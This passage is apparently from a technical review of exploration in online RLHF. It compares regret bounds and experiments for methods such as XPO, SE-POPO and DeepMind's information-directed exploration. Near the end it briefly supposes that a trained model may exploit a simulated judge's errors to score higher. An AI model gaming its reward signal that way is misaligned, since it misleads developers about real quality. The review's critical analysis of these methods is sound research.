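| Calibration with the previous policy | Penalized, both responses | T^((1+η)/(1+2η)) | None |

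The bounds in the first three rows treat η as fixed, and the greedy bounds also assume that utilities span a modest range. In that setting, the reference policy keeps sampling every response that matters to the penalized objective, and a strong penalty makes the other responses almost irrelevant. For η around 1, the greedy bound is convincing, and an exploration bonus may not be worth adding.

When η is between 50 and 100, as in InstructGPT, the bound for greedy sampling is too large to explain why the method works. XPO then has the better guarantee if the utility range R is small. With R = 1, XPO's exponential factor is 7.4, while the greedy factor is at least 10^43. When R is large, SE-POPO avoids both exponential factors, but its theorem bounds the number of comparisons, not the losses during learning. The theorem also requires 1/η to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the objective is effectively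 utility without the KL penalty.

### What each method has to compute

Greedy sampling requires an exact fit, which is easy for linear utility, and exact draws from a Gibbs policy, which are harder for text. SpannerSampling draws responses from the reference policy until one is accepted. This takes about nine draws in the example with η = 5, but it can take an enormous number for long texts. Foster and colleagues' sampling lower bound shows that some problems have no computationally efficient alternative.

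KL-UCB needs the same draws for û + b. For a general function class, it must also search over pairs of functions, the same step that slows the algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop*.

XPO samples directly from the trained network, which produces text token by token. Each training step also takes little computation, because a language model can compute log π for a stored response in one pass. However, the theorem assumes that the learner finds the global minimum of the loss in every round. This is hard because the exploration term makes the loss non-convex, even for policies that are linear in their features before normalization. Xie and colleagues note that the loss becomes convex when the penalty is very strong, and they expect the problem to become harder as the penalty weakens, which is when exploration matters most.

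Training with SE-POPO's exploration term also takes a lot of compute, because the term's gradient requires fresh responses from the policy at each step. Chen and colleagues replace it with a simpler term that needs responses only from the sampler, and they prove that the preference bound still holds when η is large. Their theorem also assumes exact optimization. Ordinary gradient training of a language model may stop at a local minimum, and none of these regret bounds covers that case.

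## Experiments in simulation and on language models

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the utility function, so they know the best option and can compute regret exactly. Nobody knows the best policy for a language model, so researchers report accuracy, win rates and running time instead.

### Regret curves in simulation

Kayal and colleagues tested their kernel method against MaxMinLCB, the method by Pásztor and colleagues that had the best earlier bound. A program drew every answer from the sigmoid model. Some test problems were smooth random functions on an interval, with 300 comparisons per run. Two others had 2,000 comparisons: the Ackley function, which has many local optima, and a choice among 275 restaurants based on Yelp reviews. An OpenAI model computed 32 numbers from the reviews to describe each restaurant. The utilities were one user's star ratings, with estimates for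 restaurants the user hadn't rated.

The new method's regret, averaged over 60 runs, was lower than MaxMinLCB's on every problem. It stayed nearly flat while the method explored, and dropped sharply when the method removed options.

These curves can't confirm the √T rate. The method removes options only three times in 2,000 comparisons (after about 45, 345 and 1,120), which is too few times to estimate an exponent. The runs are also far shorter than the theorem's minimum T, which is of order κ⁴, or about 240,000 when utilities differ by at most 3.

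The method also used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. For the restaurant problem and a 5 percent chance of failure, the theorem's formula multiplies the uncertainty by at least 9, but Kayal and colleagues tuned this multiplier and used 0.1. With a multiplier of 9, the method would have removed options much more slowly.

Verma and colleagues tested neural networks on nonlinear utilities. In each round, the learner chose among five options with five random features each, and the utility was either 10(x·θ)² or cos(3x·θ). Over 20 runs, their two neural algorithms had lower regret than three linear ones, whose regret grew in proportion to T. This is expected, because no linear function fits either utility. The comparison was fair to the linear algorithms, because Verma and colleagues tuned the exploration constant for two of them and reused it for the neural ones.

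The theorem doesn't explain the neural algorithms' low regret. Its proof treats the network as almost linear in its parameters, with an error of order t^(4/3) divided by the sixth root of the network's width. Ignoring constants, keeping this error below 1 for 100 rounds requires a width of 10^16, but the experiments used a width of 50. Differences in the squared utility can also reach about 60 for a typical θ, which puts κ above 10^26 and makes the bound useless for any practical T.

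### Accuracy and training time of the one-pass update

Li and colleagues compared their one-pass update with refitting on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four model responses each. GPT-4 scored the responses, so the preferences are GPT-4's and not people's. In one test, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, which it picked either at random or by uncertainty. The results for Qwen were:

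| Update | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy, percent | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting | Random | 67.36 ± 0.5 | 4,653 ± 121 |
| Refitting | By uncertainty | 67.25 ± 0.4 | 4,701 ± 103 |
| One-pass | Random | 66.80 ± 0.5 | 1,312 ± 47 |
| One-pass | By uncertainty | 67.11 ± 0.5 | 1,325 ± 54 |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the reward model agrees with the label. The one-pass update was about 3.5 times as fast as refitting, and the difference in accuracy was within the spread. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for Llama. The Qwen results don't support their conclusion that choosing comparisons by uncertainty beats choosing them at random. Choosing by uncertainty was 0.3 points more accurate with the one-pass update and 0.1 points less accurate with refitting, and both differences are smaller than the spread.

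The one-pass method saves time, but much less than the theory suggests. If the baseline had reprocessed all earlier comparisons after every batch of eight, it would have processed about 2.6 million records, against 6,400 for the one-pass method. The baseline may have refitted less thoroughly, or most of the time may have gone into running the 7-billion-parameter network, which both methods must run. A single total time also can't show whether the time per round stays constant as data accumulates.

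In another test, the learner received 30,000 comparisons that it did not choose. The one-pass method reached a lower loss and higher accuracy than the baseline when both used plain gradient steps. Its lead was smaller when both used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The smaller lead is more relevant because developers normally use Adam or a variant of it.

### Measuring regret on a language model

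Li and colleagues also simulated deployment by splitting a set of prompts into 20 parts and having a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answer them in order. After each part, the learner generated 64 responses, selected pairs to compare, and updated both the reward model and the policy. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge. The proposed selection rule, which pairs the top-ranked response with another ranked near the top, earned more total reward than choosing random pairs, the two highest-ranked responses, or the highest- and lowest-ranked.

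If two learners answer the same prompts, the difference between their regrets equals the difference between their total rewards, because the best policy's reward cancels out. The experiment can therefore rank the learners by regret according to this judge, as long as it counts the reward of every response shown. It can't show how fast regret grows. For example, if the best policy would earn 0.90 per round, learners that earn 0.70 and 0.72 both have regret that grows in proportion to T.

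An experimenter could measure regret more directly by having a simulated judge score all 64 responses and using the best of them as the baseline. This would still miss any better response that the model never produced.

### SE-POPO against greedy and exploring baselines

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with two other methods that train on the model's own responses: online DPO, which has no exploration term, and XPO, which has one. They started from a Llama-3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning and ran three iterations of each method, with a Llama-based reward model supplying the preferences. After the third iteration, the results were:

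| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

The same reward model judged the two win-rate columns. The next two columns are public benchmarks with a different judge, usually a GPT-4 model.

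SE-POPO came first in all four tests, but its lead was small in most of them, and the table has no error estimates. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1 point for a win rate of 92 percent, which is roughly SE-POPO's lead over DPO. Its 4-point lead on the length-adjusted benchmark is more convincing, but Chen and colleagues give such benchmarks little weight because they think the same judge should evaluate a method in training and testing. Of nine academic tasks, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

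On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 68.2 percent after two iterations and 73.3 percent after three. By interpolation, it would have matched DPO's final 72.4 percent after about 2.8 iterations, saving roughly 6 percent of the labels. The theoretical advantage of SE-POPO over XPO for large utility ranges is not visible at this scale.

Both exploring methods also produced responses about 4 percent longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues explain that the exploration term tends to favor longer text because it lowers the probability of responses the sampler has produced. Judges often prefer longer answers, so part of the lead in the unadjusted win rates may come from length.

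A separate experiment gives clearer support for the theory behind SE-POPO. Chen and colleagues ran online DPO twice, drawing both responses from the current policy in the first run and taking the second response from the starting model in the other. After three iterations, the first run had a win rate of 91.2 percent against the starting model and an average reward of −0.02, while the second had a win rate of 89.4 percent and an average reward of −2.63. (The paper's table swaps the two rewards, which contradicts its text and main results.) Comparisons with the weak starting model taught the policy to beat that model but did little to improve it further, as expected from the flat ends of the sigmoid.

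### Saving labels by asking about uncertain pairs

Xie and colleagues call the amount of human feedback needed a major barrier to training more capable models with RLHF. A team at Google DeepMind has measured how far exploration could reduce that amount. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs can greatly improve a reward model, but they kept the language model fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the team trains both the reward model and the language model.

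The experiment used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, computed a utility for each response, and the program drew a choice from the sigmoid model. The team compared four methods:

- Offline RLHF collects all comparisons from the starting model before training.
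- Periodic RLHF retrains from scratch at regular intervals.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64 comparisons. It samples 16 responses per prompt and shows two of them at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, but it shows the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

To measure uncertainty, the exploring method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts the probability that the first response wins. The learner picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

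This rule resembles the second step of Saha's MaxInP, but it measures uncertainty in win probability instead of utility. It therefore avoids lopsided pairs. For the same small uncertainty about utility, the variance in predicted win probability is about 1,400 times smaller for a pair with a utility gap of 5 than for an evenly matched pair.

The exploring method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The simulated judge scored each method against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

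Exploration accounts for only part of this saving, because the baseline is offline. Updating after every batch also helps, and so does adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. The constant keeps training from collapsing after some number of batches, as it did with earlier online methods. The fairest test of exploration is the comparison with online RLHF, which uses the same constant and update schedule. The exploring method did better there too, but the tenfold figure doesn't apply to that comparison.

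The paper also predicts that a million comparisons with exploration would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. This prediction extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment, so small errors in the fit would change it a lot. The fitted curves imply that the number of offline comparisons needed grows roughly as the number with exploration raised to the power 2.2. If the true power were 1.8, the saving at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold.

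### Differences between the proofs and the code

Every algorithm with a regret bound in these experiments ran in a modified form.

| Study | What the analysis assumes | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Kayal and colleagues | Exact fit, confidence width from the theorem | Gradient descent, width fixed at 1 or tuned |
| Verma and colleagues | Very wide network, exact fit, features from the initial network | Width 50, 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds, features from the current network, fixed exploration constant |
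| Li and colleagues | Full curvature matrix, projection, exact search for the pair | Damped Hessian of the current loss, at most three conjugate gradient steps, no projection, choice among sampled responses |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact optimum after every comparison, many rounds per sampler | Gradient training on three large batches, one part of the exploration term left out |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | No regret analysis | Small gradient updates, 100 networks to estimate uncertainty, 16 responses per prompt |

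When the KL penalty is weak, SE-POPO's guarantee nearly holds even without part of the exploration term. Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate that part from the sampler's responses, but the results were very poor. No theorem covers replacing exact optimization with a few gradient steps on a large network.

All three language-model studies also used a model in place of human judges. When simulated answers follow the sigmoid model exactly, the experiment doesn't test how a method performs when people's answers don't. A method may learn to exploit the judge's errors, and it would then score higher when tested with the same judge.

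### Did exploration help?

Exploring methods usually did better than greedy ones on language models, but the advantage varied widely. SE-POPO slightly outperformed online DPO in most tests. XPO had a smaller lead and did worse than DPO on MT-Bench. Li and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty made no clear difference to the Qwen reward model's accuracy, but their selection rule did help in the deployment test. The DeepMind experiment showed the clearest gain.

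One possible reason is that the DeepMind learner could change its questions after each of about 3,000 batches, whereas SE-POPO and XPO had only three iterations. The DeepMind method also keeps a separate reward model, which two of the studies found useful. The DeepMind team could not make direct policy updates competitive with its online method, and Li and colleagues found that DPO earned less reward in deployment than reward models trained with their selection rule. XPO and SE-POPO both build on DPO, so exploration may help more with a reward model than their results suggest.

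No developer has publicly described using a method with a regret guarantee to train a deployed model. Li and colleagues cite Claude and Llama 2 as projects in which online RLHF improved performance, but according to published descriptions, both developers collected data in repeated rounds without such a guarantee. DeepMind's method used prompts from a collection the company routinely uses for post-training, but it has no regret bound, and the paper presents it as research.
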